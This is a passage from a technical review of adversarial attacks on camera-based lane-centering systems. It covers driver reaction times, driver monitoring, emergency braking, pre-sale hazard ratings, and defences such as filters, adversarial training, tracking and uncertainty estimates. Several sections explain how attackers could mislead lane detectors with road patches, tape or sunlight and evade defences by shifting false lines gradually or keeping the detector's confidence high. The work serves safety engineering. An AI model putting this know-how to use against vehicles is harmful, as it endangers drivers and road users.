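Sato and colleagues use 2.5 seconds, a driver reaction time from California's handbook for commercial drivers, as the limit for a successful attack. The handbook allows 1.75 seconds to see and recognise a hazard, and another 0.75 to 1 second to act. British guidance and the National Safety Council use 3 seconds, and Sato and colleagues chose the lowest figure to avoid exaggerating their attack.

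These times are for braking. Sato and colleagues argue that they also apply to a driver whose car is steering itself, because having to move a hand to the wheel is similar to having to move a foot to the brake.

The argument doesn't work for drivers whose hands are already on the wheel. Paula and colleagues conclude from a German review of 160 sources that people driving manually need 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to steer in an urgent, surprising situation. They also cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car toward the oncoming lane. Drivers who were steering reacted after 0.69 seconds on average, and drivers using partial automation after 1.27 seconds.

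For an inattentive driver, 2.5 seconds is too short. Sato and colleagues mention a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working. Walter Huang, who had corrected the same kind of error on earlier mornings, did nothing in the 5.9 seconds he had at Mountain View.

A more realistic threshold would barely change the main result of the road-patch study, because the patches took only about 0.9 seconds to move the car out of its lane. The driver would have to react even sooner to prevent this. If a car steers at the UN limits, the driver has 0.84 seconds from the start of the error to keep it from touching a highway lane line, even assuming they can instantly switch its sideways acceleration to a hard 5 m/s² in the other direction. Few people would manage that, even with both hands on the wheel. But drivers holding the wheel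 could still bring the car back much sooner than those with their hands in their lap, which may determine whether leaving the lane ends in a crash.

The threshold matters more for attacks that are easier to carry out. Sato, Shen and colleagues report in *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle* that the car left its lane in 0.89 seconds when the attacker laid all 15 pieces of the patch, 1.28 seconds with eight pieces and 1.63 seconds with six. The six-piece version succeeded in 76% of scenarios by the 2.5-second standard, but an alert driver with hands on the wheel could probably have stopped some of those attacks.

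### When drivers expect the failure

A steering error that takes the car off course more slowly gives the driver more time to correct it, but drivers also react to it more slowly. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) measured this with 20 people in a simulator. The car drove itself around a bend at 18 mph and then began to steer slightly wrong without warning, as it might after starting to follow the wrong marking. Participants rested their hands on the moving wheel and took over by pulling a paddle behind it. Each completed 192 trials, with errors that would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 to 19.5 seconds.

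If F is the number of seconds the car would need to leave the road by itself, the average time left when the driver took over was:

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × F

For an error that takes 2.2 seconds, this gives a reaction time of 1.1 seconds, with 1.1 seconds left. For one that takes 5 seconds, the driver reacted after 2.9 seconds and had 2.1 seconds left. Each extra second that the error took therefore added only about a third of a second to the time left.

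That margin was nearly always enough. The car left the road nine times, or in 0.25% of trials by the researchers' count. But every trial contained a steering error, and the participants had little to do but wait for it. Mole and colleagues used their data to model a car that stops turning in a bend. The modelled risk of leaving the lane was 1.3% for an error that would take the car out of it in two seconds. When they made the simulated drivers respond one second later to allow for surprise, more than 75% of the failures ended outside the lane, both on a rural road where the car would leave the lane in 1.6 seconds and on a motorway where it would take 2.7.

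The added second is the weak point of that estimate. It comes from studies in which the car prompted the driver to take over, and nobody knows whether surprise adds the same delay when the car gives no signal. Surprise almost certainly adds some delay, though, and the estimate shows how quickly even a small one uses up the margin.

Distraction has a similar effect even when the driver's eyes stay on the road. In half of the trials, participants listened for certain letters and pressed a button when they heard one. In those trials, they took control 0.19 seconds later on average, and for a given amount of time left they turned the wheel about 12% less. The modelled risk for a two-second error rose from 1.3% to 4.4%.

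Choosing or training better drivers would solve only part of the problem, because someone who usually reacts quickly will sometimes react late. About 61% of the variation in the model's predictions came from the same person reacting faster on one occasion than on another, and 35% from differences between people.

This experiment did not test the fastest steering errors. Mole and colleagues count a car as off the road when its centre crosses the edge. By that measure, a car misled at the UN limits in a 3.6 m lane leaves the road in about 1.4 seconds. If the formula still holds for errors this fast, a driver who expects the error takes over with 0.8 seconds left, and one who needs an extra second takes over after the car has left the road.

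The driver's failure rate in the safety argument therefore depends on how suddenly the car makes the error. Drivers are a good safeguard when the car drifts toward an old line, but a poor one when it turns suddenly. Road conditions cause both kinds of error, but an attacker can choose to cause the sudden kind.

### Drivers who were watching and still crashed

In a steering failure, the car does something visibly wrong. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) instead examined what happens when the car drives normally toward an obstacle it will not avoid. Victor and colleagues ran three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track in Sweden. The participants supervised a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat controlled it.

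In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the reactions of 76 of these drivers step by step. For 30 minutes the Volvo followed another car at up to 70 km/h without a mistake. Then the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed an inflatable car or a garbage bag about three seconds away. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver.

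Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. Almost everyone had been looking at the road for the last two seconds. A third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never began to steer. Yet the object had been visible for a few seconds when the Volvo was about 11 seconds away, and the instructions had warned drivers that they might have to deal with objects in the lane.

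Of the 21 drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the system, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. However, the drivers rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have affected their answers.

Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as those who did not have to (9 of 30, or 30%, compared with 12 of 46, or 26%), and they began to steer no earlier. Holding the wheel may help more with a steering error, because the driver can feel the wheel turn. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers who ignored attention reminders had to put their hands on the wheel. This rule led to more successful corrections when the car drifted out of its lane.

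The 28% is therefore not an estimate of how many drivers would miss a steering error, but the reason for the delay still applies. A car that moves toward the line in a bend may look as if it is about to correct itself, and a driver who has seen it do so many times has good reason to wait. The participants in the experiment by Paula and colleagues waited until the car was at the line.

Half of the participants had experience with driver assistance and had read a sheet on the system's limits, based on the Volkswagen and Tesla manuals, but they did not react measurably faster than the others in the first test. In a second test, the car braked hard for no reason with a truck behind it. According to the sheet, pressing the accelerator would override the braking, but 25 of the 32 drivers did not override it before the car stopped.

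*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, supports this. Faced with hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision with the hands-off system on than when they drove manually. They were not consistently slower to look at the hazard, so the delay was mostly between seeing it and acting. The study did not include steering failures, in which a hands-free driver would also have to reach for the wheel.

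### Whether a manipulated road looks suspicious

If a sudden error leaves too little time to correct it, the driver's best chance is to become suspicious of the road before the car reaches the altered part. Two groups of researchers who study these attacks asked people whether they would.

Sato and colleagues showed 100 people, recruited online, still images of a local road from the driver's seat. The images showed the road at five moments, from three seconds to one second before the car would leave its lane. In the last image, the patch was 7 m away and about to take effect. Participants had to imagine that lane centering was on and say whether they would take over.

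Even for the most visible patch, fewer than 25% would have taken over by the last image, and fewer than 20% at 2.5 seconds or earlier. For the two fainter versions, under 15% would have taken over at those earlier moments, about the same as for a patch with no pattern. Most people evidently don't see a dirty road surface as a reason to take over.

The researchers excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road, so the sample leaned toward people who trust these systems. They wanted to filter out random answers and study the people most likely to use lane centering, and they acknowledge the possible bias. A still image also can't show how a real driver would respond to a large patch as the car approaches it.

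One objection is that a strange-looking patch might alert drivers and make them react faster. Sato and colleagues reply that the car leaves its lane one second after the patch takes effect, and that the physical movement alone takes 0.75 seconds, which leaves 0.25 seconds to perceive the problem. That reply is persuasive for a driver whose hands are in their lap, but the 0.75 seconds is again a figure for braking, and someone already holding the wheel needs less time.

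The 83.6% figure from the shadow study, *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, is harder to interpret. Sixty licensed drivers watched videos from the CARLA simulator and pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. In some videos, strips of sunlight lay beside the real lane markings. The viewers did not press the bar while the strips were in view in 80% of the trials on a clear day and 85% on a wet road.

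The researchers also showed a clear day without strips, and viewers raised an alarm in 14% of those trials, compared with 20% of trials with strips. The strips accounted for perhaps six percentage points, which suggests that hardly anyone found them odd. This comparison is better evidence that the strips are inconspicuous than the 83.6% figure itself.

The strips were easier to notice in the test than they would be in traffic, because the viewers were looking for anything unusual, the road was empty, and the car moved at only 2.2 to 2.8 metres per second, roughly a jogging pace. But people may disregard odd lighting in a computer-generated video that would draw their attention on a real street.

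Both studies measured whether people find the road suspicious, not whether they would notice the car turning. In the shadow study's videos, CARLA's built-in driving function moved the car. It follows the simulator's map instead of a camera, so the viewers presumably never saw the strips steer the car off course. A driver who sees nothing suspicious in a patch of sunlight may still grab the wheel when the car heads for the kerb. The driver may have time to do so at low speed, since a car takes almost eight seconds to pass a 35 m strip at 10 mph, but only 1.3 seconds at 60 mph.

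### Monitoring the driver

Driver monitoring is supposed to keep drivers ready to correct steering errors. The older method uses a torque sensor in the steering column, which measures how hard the driver twists the wheel. If the sensor detects no twisting for a set time, the car displays a reminder, then sounds an alarm and eventually switches off the steering assistance.

Torque on the steering wheel is a poor sign of attention. The sensor does not detect a hand that rests on the wheel without twisting it. Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described getting warnings with their hands on the wheel, and one said that the system had switched itself off for this reason. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a driver can prevent the warnings with a slight pull on the wheel while reading a message.

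After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB concluded that steering torque is an ineffective measure of driver engagement, and that Tesla's monitoring had made it easier for the driver to become complacent and inattentive. The reminders can also come too late. If a system allows 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, a car at 72 km/h travels 300 m before the first reminder, while a steering error can take it out of its lane in one second.

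Newer systems use a camera that follows the driver's head and eyes. It can catch someone who holds the wheel while looking at a phone, and hands-free systems need it in place of a check on the hands. But a camera can only establish where the driver is looking. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that drivers' minds also wander unintentionally, especially during monotonous tasks. Drivers whose minds have wandered then need time to work out what is happening around them.

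The Volvo experiments directly test whether reminders help, because participants received them when they looked away too long or too often and, in some groups, when they let go of the wheel. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 28% of the drivers still crashed. Evidently, alerts can change where drivers look and whether they hold the wheel without changing what they expect of the car.

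A camera may still identify the drivers most at risk. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, a separate analysis by Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Slow responses to the reminders were another warning sign. A system that tracked these habits over a whole trip could switch itself off for such drivers, whereas one that checks only the latest glance would classify them as attentive at the critical moment.

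No form of driver monitoring can warn the driver that the car has misread the road, because the system doesn't detect its own error. De Winter, at Delft University of Technology, investigated a design in which the driver doesn't have to supervise the computer. The driver steers, and the computer takes control only while an eye tracker detects that the driver is distracted. Misleading markings could then misdirect the car only during those moments, when the driver would be too distracted to correct it.

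## Whether other safety features and defences prevent the crash

If the driver reacts too late, avoiding a crash depends on the car's other safety features, mainly lane departure warning, collision warning and automatic emergency braking. These help only if they still work when lane detection fails. Lane-following cars are particularly at risk of common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once, because several of their functions may use the same camera and sometimes the same software.

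### What happened in the Camry

Other safety features did not prevent collisions when Sato and colleagues fed false lane lines into OpenPilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs. OpenPilot provided lane centering, adaptive cruise control and lane departure warning, while Toyota's own equipment provided collision warning and emergency braking.

The lane departure warning did not go off in any run. It uses the distance between the car and the detected lines, which came from the same lane detector that the steering used. A car that closely follows a false lane therefore registers as safely inside its lane, so the warning adds almost no protection against a misread lane.

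Toyota's equipment did not depend on OpenPilot's lane detector, but it did little better. The collision warning came on in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 6 m from the boxes. If the car had been travelling at the test speed of 28 mph and had braked from that moment at 9 m/s², about the most that tyres allow on a dry road, it would still have hit the boxes at about 16 mph. The emergency brakes never engaged. Sato and colleagues suggest, based on the car's manual, that Toyota designed them to engage only when a collision is extremely likely, to avoid needless sudden stops.

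Emergency braking typically relies on the time to collision, which is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. When a car approaches a slower vehicle in its lane, this time shrinks over several seconds. A barrier beside the lane is not in the car's path until the car turns toward it, so after a sudden steering error the system has only a fraction of a second to respond.

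The trial covered one car at one speed. Cardboard reflects radar weakly, so radar-based brakes might respond sooner to a truck than to the boxes. In five of the runs, the side of the car hit the boxes, and emergency braking is not meant for such collisions.

### What emergency braking can do about a steering error

Braking did better in the 2025 simulation study *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. OpenPilot 0.9.7 drove at 50 mph toward a slower vehicle while the researchers falsified the measured distance to that vehicle, the curvature of the car's path, or both. Without safeguards, every run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each set of safeguards prevented. "Command limits" block acceleration and braking commands outside a set range.

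| Safeguards | False distance | False curvature | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Emergency braking that uses the falsified data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command limits and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

A common-cause failure can make automatic braking much less effective. When the distance data was falsified, the same braking function prevented every accident if it had its own sensor, but only 19% if it relied on the falsified data.

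Braking also prevented about 40% of the accidents caused by false curvature, but only because every scenario had a slower vehicle ahead. Closing in on that vehicle triggered the brakes, which stopped the car before it left its lane. On an empty road, nothing would have triggered them. A quicker driver, who reacted after one second, prevented 77.5% of these accidents, more than any automatic safeguard did.

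In the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but only about half when emergency braking and command limits were added. The command limits are the likelier cause of this drop, because the driver prevented just 38% with the limits and no emergency braking. Adding the braking therefore helped, which doesn't fit the researchers' conclusion that emergency braking can interfere with the driver. The result still shows that an extra safeguard can make the whole system less safe.

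New rules for emergency braking do little about steering errors. In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standard that requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians by day and night. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the requirement for vehicles applies only when the vehicle ahead is in the same lane and facing the same way. The requirements it describes do not cover barriers or oncoming traffic. A car could therefore meet them and still hit the concrete barrier or the oncoming truck in the road-patch simulations, or the crash cushion at Mountain View.

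Carmakers may also get more time to comply. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency's tests of model year 2025 cars had shown that current systems struggle at high speeds and in low light. Emergency braking is already standard on almost all new light vehicles in the United States, so the delay concerns how well it works. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the proposal also sets out how to check that a braking system can detect its own malfunctions. Detecting malfunctions would not help when a car misreads a lane, because every component is working normally.

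### Filtering the image

Preventing the steering error would be better than braking after it. The simplest defence is to alter each camera image slightly before the lane detector processes it. Many adversarial examples depend on fine differences between pixels, which compression, blurring or added noise can destroy.

Sato and colleagues tested five such filters against their road patches. All five reduced the attack's success at strong enough settings, but they also made the car start to leave its lane on unaltered roads. At settings that did not impair normal driving, the patches still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. The filters probably failed because the patches have a coarse, visible pattern, which they need in order to work when printed and viewed from a moving car.

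Filters did not work well against strips of sunlight either. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* applied four of them to images in which a strip had fooled one of three lane detectors. Adding noise or blurring the image removed almost none of the false lines, and reducing the number of colour levels removed at most about 18%. The most extreme JPEG compression removed 39% to 45% but visibly ruined the image. At qualities more suitable for driving, compression typically removed less than 25%. A strip of sunlight is about as large and bright as a painted line, so a filter that erases one will probably erase the other.

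### Training on altered examples

Developers can also train the detector on altered images together with the correct lane lines. In adversarial training, the software searches for the most harmful alteration of each training image and then adjusts the network to resist it. The training looks for network weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all images:

max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

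Here x is the image, δ is an alteration within set limits, y is the true position of the lines and L measures the detector's error. Searching for δ makes training much slower, but the finished detector runs as fast as before.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists work in which Blazevic and colleagues trained lane detectors in this way. Neither Sato and colleagues nor the shadow study tested this training against their own attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that training on difficult examples made lane detectors 4.23% more robust to natural shadows and reflections. Their earlier tests showed that hardening detectors against adversarial examples can slightly reduce accuracy on natural illusions, so developers need to train and test for both.

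Training is more promising against patches than against false lines. The road beneath a patch still has its real lane lines, so the detector has a clear correct answer to learn. A well-placed strip of tape or sunlight can look the same as paint in a single image, and a detector that learns to ignore it may also ignore real lines.

### Tracking lines over time

Real lane lines rarely jump sideways, so software can compare each new detection with where it expects the line to be. A Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, predicts the line's position from earlier images and the car's motion, and then corrects the prediction:

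new estimate = prediction + K × (detected position − prediction)

K is between 0 and 1. A low value means that the filter trusts its prediction more than the new image.

This was the best defence in the shadow study, preventing 58.5% to 68.0% of false lanes, depending on the detector. The test measured whether the software accepted a false lane, not whether a car with this defence would stay on the road.

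A filter like this mainly delays an error that persists. If K is 0.2 and the detected line jumps a metre to the left and stays there, then at 20 images a second the estimate moves 67 cm in a quarter of a second and 89 cm in half a second. A lower K would delay the error longer, but the car would also respond more slowly when the lane really shifts, for example at roadworks.

Some trackers also reject any detection that is too far from the prediction. An attacker can evade this check by moving the false line gradually. If the software accepts shifts of up to 10 cm per image, a false line can still move 2 m in a second. A limit of 2 cm would allow only 40 cm in a second, so a car following the false lane would take almost two seconds to reach a highway line. That would give the driver more time to correct the error.

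### Slowing down when the model is uncertain

A car could also become more cautious when its lane detector is unsure. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) found that OpenPilot's confidence in the lane lines drops sharply as the car approaches a road patch. OpenPilot then relies more on the path that its network predicts directly, but the patch bends that path too.

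Their defence estimates how far each point on a lane line might be from its reported position. It adds two kinds of uncertainty:

σ²_total = σ²_data + σ²_model

The first term covers noise in the image, which the network estimates itself. The second covers gaps in what the network has learned. To measure these gaps, the software processes the image 20 times, switching off a random 20% of units in parts of the network each time, and calculates how much the outputs vary. If they vary a lot, the image is probably unlike those in the training data.

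When confidence falls below a threshold, the software reuses its most confident detection from the last 0.35 seconds. It then plans a path that allows for the uncertainty in both lines, and brakes hard if the car is going too fast.

In a driving simulator, road patches moved a car running the original OpenPilot sideways by 0.8 to 1.2 m, but by only 0.1 to 0.4 m with this defence. With the defence, the car would stay in a highway lane but might still cross the line on a narrow local road.

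Hard braking on a busy highway can cause a crash, so the danger of braking when confidence drops depends on how often it drops on unaltered roads. Jiao and colleagues found confidence fairly stable on those roads, but they give no false alarm rate. If the system switched off the steering instead, the driver may need more than a second to take over. Cars also need to detect when ordinary conditions blind the camera, and US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's software warns drivers properly in low visibility.

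This defence is probably weaker against false lines that look real, such as the small marks that a Tesla detected as a lane with high confidence.

### Checking against other sources

A mistake that the system makes with high confidence is easier to catch with information that doesn't come from the camera. Sato and colleagues discuss stored maps and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, but tested neither as a defence. The table shows what these and other sources could reveal in principle.

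| Source | Printed patch | Painted or taped false line | Projected light or sunlight | Likely causes of false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored map of lane lines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roadworks, errors in the car's position |
| Lidar | Probably | Often not, if it reflects like paint | Yes | Worn or wet markings |
| Radar | Only if the false path leads toward a detectable object | Same | Same | Guard rails on bends |
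| Path of the vehicles ahead | If there are any | If there are any | If there are any | Lane changes and exits |

Lidar can find lane lines because paint and asphalt reflect its laser differently. It supplies its own light, so it would not mistake a sunlit strip of asphalt for paint. In 2021, Sato and colleagues wrote that each sensor cost at least $4,000. They considered detailed maps more realistic for Level 2 cars, although Tesla had rejected such maps as a "non-scalable approach". The hands-off systems that AAA tested in 2025 work only on highways their makers have mapped.

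Comparing the lane lines a car detects with those on a map is difficult even when the map is accurate. If the car misjudges its heading by one degree, the mapped line 20 m ahead appears 35 cm from its true position, which is almost half the room a car has on each side in a highway lane. The software has to tolerate differences of this size, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance.

Comparing the planned path with that of the vehicle ahead might have helped in the Mountain View crash, where the vehicle ahead stayed on the highway as the Tesla steered into the gore. This check would be less useful against the road-patch attack, which assumes a clear road ahead.

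A source is a good check only if the same trick doesn't also mislead it. Maps that a car builds from its own cameras as it drives don't meet this condition, since Lou and colleagues distorted such maps with a flashlight and a roadside patch. A system that combines a camera with lidar is harder to fool, but it is still possible. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that keeps the false data consistent between the two sensors, though it targeted the detection of objects rather than lane lines.

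The car must also steer correctly after it notices a disagreement. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* tested a second neural network that took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. Even with sensor data that was assumed to be correct, this network prevented only 40% of the accidents caused by false curvature. When the distance to the vehicle ahead was false, it prevented nearly all forward collisions, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66% of runs.

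### Attackers who know the defence

Tracking and uncertainty estimates succeeded in tests against attacks that were not designed to beat them. A real attacker could buy a car with the defence and study it. In a white-box attack, the search for a pattern that moves the car as far as possible would then need only one more condition, that the defence does not react. Against Jiao and colleagues' method, for example, the attacker would look for a patch that bends the detected lane while keeping confidence high.

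Such a patch may not exist, or may have to be larger or more visible, but only a test can establish that. The 55% to 91% reduction in sideways movement is therefore evidence about existing patches, but a poor guide to how well the defence would work against attackers who know about it. The failures of image filters are more conclusive, because an attacker who knows about a filter can do at least as well as one who doesn't.

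Attackers can also set off a defence on purpose. If a car brakes hard whenever its lane detector is uncertain, an attacker can make it brake just by confusing the detector, which is easier than steering the car along a chosen path. Gupta and Passerone describe how fake objects on electronic displays can already trigger emergency braking.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

A more sensitive defence could catch more attacks, but it would also raise more false alarms on ordinary roads. At 20 images a second, a car processes 72,000 images an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags one image in 10,000 would raise about seven false alarms an hour. Waiting for five suspicious images in a row would remove many of these, but it would take a quarter of a second, and a patch can move the car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds.

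Because attacks are rare, most alarms would be false even with a very good detector. Suppose one trip in a million crosses a manipulated road, and the detector catches 99% of these attacks but raises a false alarm on one ordinary trip in 1,000. Then only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. A driver who gets many false alarms will probably learn to ignore them or switch the system off.

Emergency braking already sometimes activates when nothing is in the way. Truck drivers told US regulators that guard rails on bends and shadows from overpasses had triggered their brakes, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. In 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in their lane.

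The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the car does in response. Limiting the steering more tightly for a second or two is barely noticeable on a straight road, so a car could do it often. Hard braking requires much stronger evidence. None of the published tests of lane centering defences cited here measures this trade-off over thousands of miles of ordinary driving, so it is unclear which defences a carmaker could use.

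### Better road markings

Road authorities can make lane detection easier without changing the cars. Wider lines help because they cover more of the camera image. A 15 cm line looks as wide to the camera at 45 m as a 10 cm line does at 30 m. Removing old lines completely after roadworks also leaves fewer wrong lines that the detector could select.

The main US rule sets minimum night-time brightness for lane and edge lines on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, according to the Federal Register (2022). It uses retroreflectivity, a measure of how much light from the headlights the markings send back toward the car. The minimum for roads with limits of 70 mph or more is 100 millicandelas per square metre per lux, as AsphaltPro's *FHWA’s Minimum Retroreflectivity Standards Now In Place* explains. Roads that are sufficiently lit or carry fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day are exempt. The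 Federal Highway Administration wrote the rule mainly for human drivers, but Traffic Technology Today's *FHWA publishes final rule on retroreflective road markings* notes that it should also help driver assistance find the lines.

Road agencies had until September 6, 2026 to have a maintenance method in place and in use, according to training material from Auburn University. Some lines may still have been too dim at that date.

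The rule would have done little to protect Walter Huang. It covers edge lines like the faded one in his lane, but he crashed in daylight, when a line's contrast with the road matters more than how well it reflects headlights. The rule also excludes chevrons and crosshatching, the usual ways to mark a gore as off limits.

EU Directive 2019/1936 requires member states to pay attention to how well human drivers and driver assistance systems can read road markings, but it sets no minimum brightness or width for the markings.

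Better markings mostly protect against wear, but they also make some attacks harder. Short drawn lines and single strips of sunlight had little effect on OpenPilot on marked roads, whereas a few stickers misled a Tesla at an intersection where the painted lines stopped. Continuing the lines through intersections could therefore remove an easy place to attack, as long as the extra lines don't confuse turning drivers.

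The printed patches worked even where the road markings were good, and a clean road surface can help an attacker who uses faint marks. Regular inspections would eventually find a patch or sticker, but not projected light or a strip of sunlight that appears for an hour a day.

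## How these systems are assessed before sale

Whether a carmaker builds in any of these defences depends partly on what it must demonstrate before sale. Engineers usually start with a hazard analysis, listing what could go wrong and deciding how much care each danger deserves. Technical standards, most of them voluntary, describe how to do this. In Europe and China, the carmaker then needs an authority's approval, while in the United States it certifies its own cars.

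### From functions to hazards

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) presents such an analysis, done for NHTSA. It covers a generic system rather than one maker's product and follows the first phase of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics.

The team listed 24 functions, such as detecting the left lane line or calculating the steering needed to return to the path, and applied seven guide words to each. For the steering calculation, "more than intended" means the car steers too hard, and "incorrect direction" means it steers away from the path. The team identified 153 possible malfunctions this way, 113 of which could lead to a hazard.

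A second method, systems-theoretic process analysis, starts from commands. The team examined six, such as the command to move the car sideways, and worked out when each would be dangerous if given too early, too late, too strongly or not at all. They found 48 dangerous combinations. The two methods led to almost the same hazards, which the team merged into five.

| Hazard | Level 1, or Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver |
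| --- | --- | --- |
| The car steers too little and leaves its lane | B | D |
| The car steers itself out of its lane | D | D |
| Lane centering switches off unexpectedly | B | D |
| Control passes badly between driver and system | B | D |
| Lane centering interferes with other vehicle systems | B | D |

The letters are automotive safety integrity levels. They determine how rigorously the maker has to develop and test the parts that could cause the hazard, and D is the strictest. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. The level follows from three ratings:

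- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how common the driving situation is, regardless of how often the part fails. E4 means more than 10% of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes how easily the driver or other people can avoid the harm.

ISO 26262 gives the result in a table, but for ratings of 1 or more, adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

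### Rating unintended steering out of the lane

For NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), Becker and colleagues rated each hazard in 48 driving situations. The table, drawn from the report's appendices, shows five of these situations for a Level 1 car that steers itself out of its lane.

| Situation | Likely crash | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
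| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divided highway, 100–130 km/h | Into a rigid object beside the road | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Undivided highway, 40–100 km/h | Head-on | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Divided highway, over 130 km/h | Into a rigid object beside the road | 3 | 3 | 3 | C |
| Divided highway, 100–130 km/h, during a manoeuvre such as a lane change | Into a rigid object beside the road | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |
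| Divided highway, up to 40 km/h | Into a rigid object beside the road | 1 | 4 | 1 | Quality management |

The rating is lower for speeds above 130 km/h because people seldom drive that fast, even though a crash would be worse. The overall rating for the hazard is the strictest one given for any situation, which is D.

The analysts rated this hazard higher than too little steering because it is harder to control. At 100 to 130 km/h on the same divided highway, they rated too little steering C1, "simply controllable", which gives a total of 8 and level B. They rated active steering out of the lane C3, "difficult to control or uncontrollable", even for a driver who is paying attention. In ISO 26262, C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. Their analysis for the US regulator therefore conflicts with what Tesla said a year later in response to the sticker experiment, that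 drivers can generally override a sudden steering error.

The C3 rating is somewhat pessimistic for real cars, because Becker and colleagues assumed no limit on how hard the system could steer. A maker could cite its system's steering limits to argue for C2, which would lower the level to C. Arguing for C1 would be hard, since a car within the UN limits can still reach a highway lane line in about a second.

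Becker and colleagues rated Level 2 cars twice, once with an engaged driver and once with a disengaged one, because of reports that drivers misuse these cars. They cited a study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others suggesting that a driver's attention takes about ten seconds to return to the road. All five hazards reach level D when the driver is disengaged. A manufacturer that wants the lower ratings has to show that the car's design keeps the driver engaged. A sensor that only measures torque on the steering wheel is weak evidence of this.

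### What the strictest level leaves out

For random hardware failures, level D sets a target of less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. If a million cars each used lane centering for 200 hours a year, this target would allow at most two such failures a year across the fleet.

The hardware target doesn't cover cases where the camera works but the system picks the wrong line. In AAA's 2025 road test, the cars centred themselves inadequately nearly twice an hour. Many of those errors were minor, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the target, but it shows that a hardware target is a poor measure of lane detection.

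Becker and colleagues explicitly excluded perception failures and poor lighting from their main analysis unless an electronic malfunction caused them. They derived 47 safety requirements from the analysis and added 26 that fall outside ISO 26262. One of the additions is that the system should detect perception failures, including those caused by "ghost markings", skid marks and debris. That is the right requirement for a lane-following car, but they don't explain how a system could meet it.

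Three other additions concern security and call for following the industry's best practice, keeping intruders out of the control module and detecting unauthorised access to the car's internal network. The appendices also list a "malicious intruder" as a possible cause of bad input to the controller and of errors on the network, but not as a possible cause of a wrong sensor reading. The analysts evidently pictured an attacker with access to the car's electronics, and the analysis doesn't cover someone who puts white tape on the road to mislead the sensors.

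### Which standard covers an altered road

ISO 26262 is one of several standards that cover different risks in modern cars. ISO 21448 covers harm from foreseeable misuse and from systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval and has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from 2024, extends the safety standards to components that use AI.

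| Document | Danger it covers | Tar seam mistaken for a line | False line that someone lays on purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | No | No |
| ISO 21448 | Limits of a system that works as designed | Yes | Depends on the reading |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on a vehicle's electronic systems | No | Depends on the reading |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cyber threats to vehicles | No | Depends on the reading |
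| ISO/PAS 8800 | Unsafe behaviour caused by AI components | Yes | Probably, as an error of the model |

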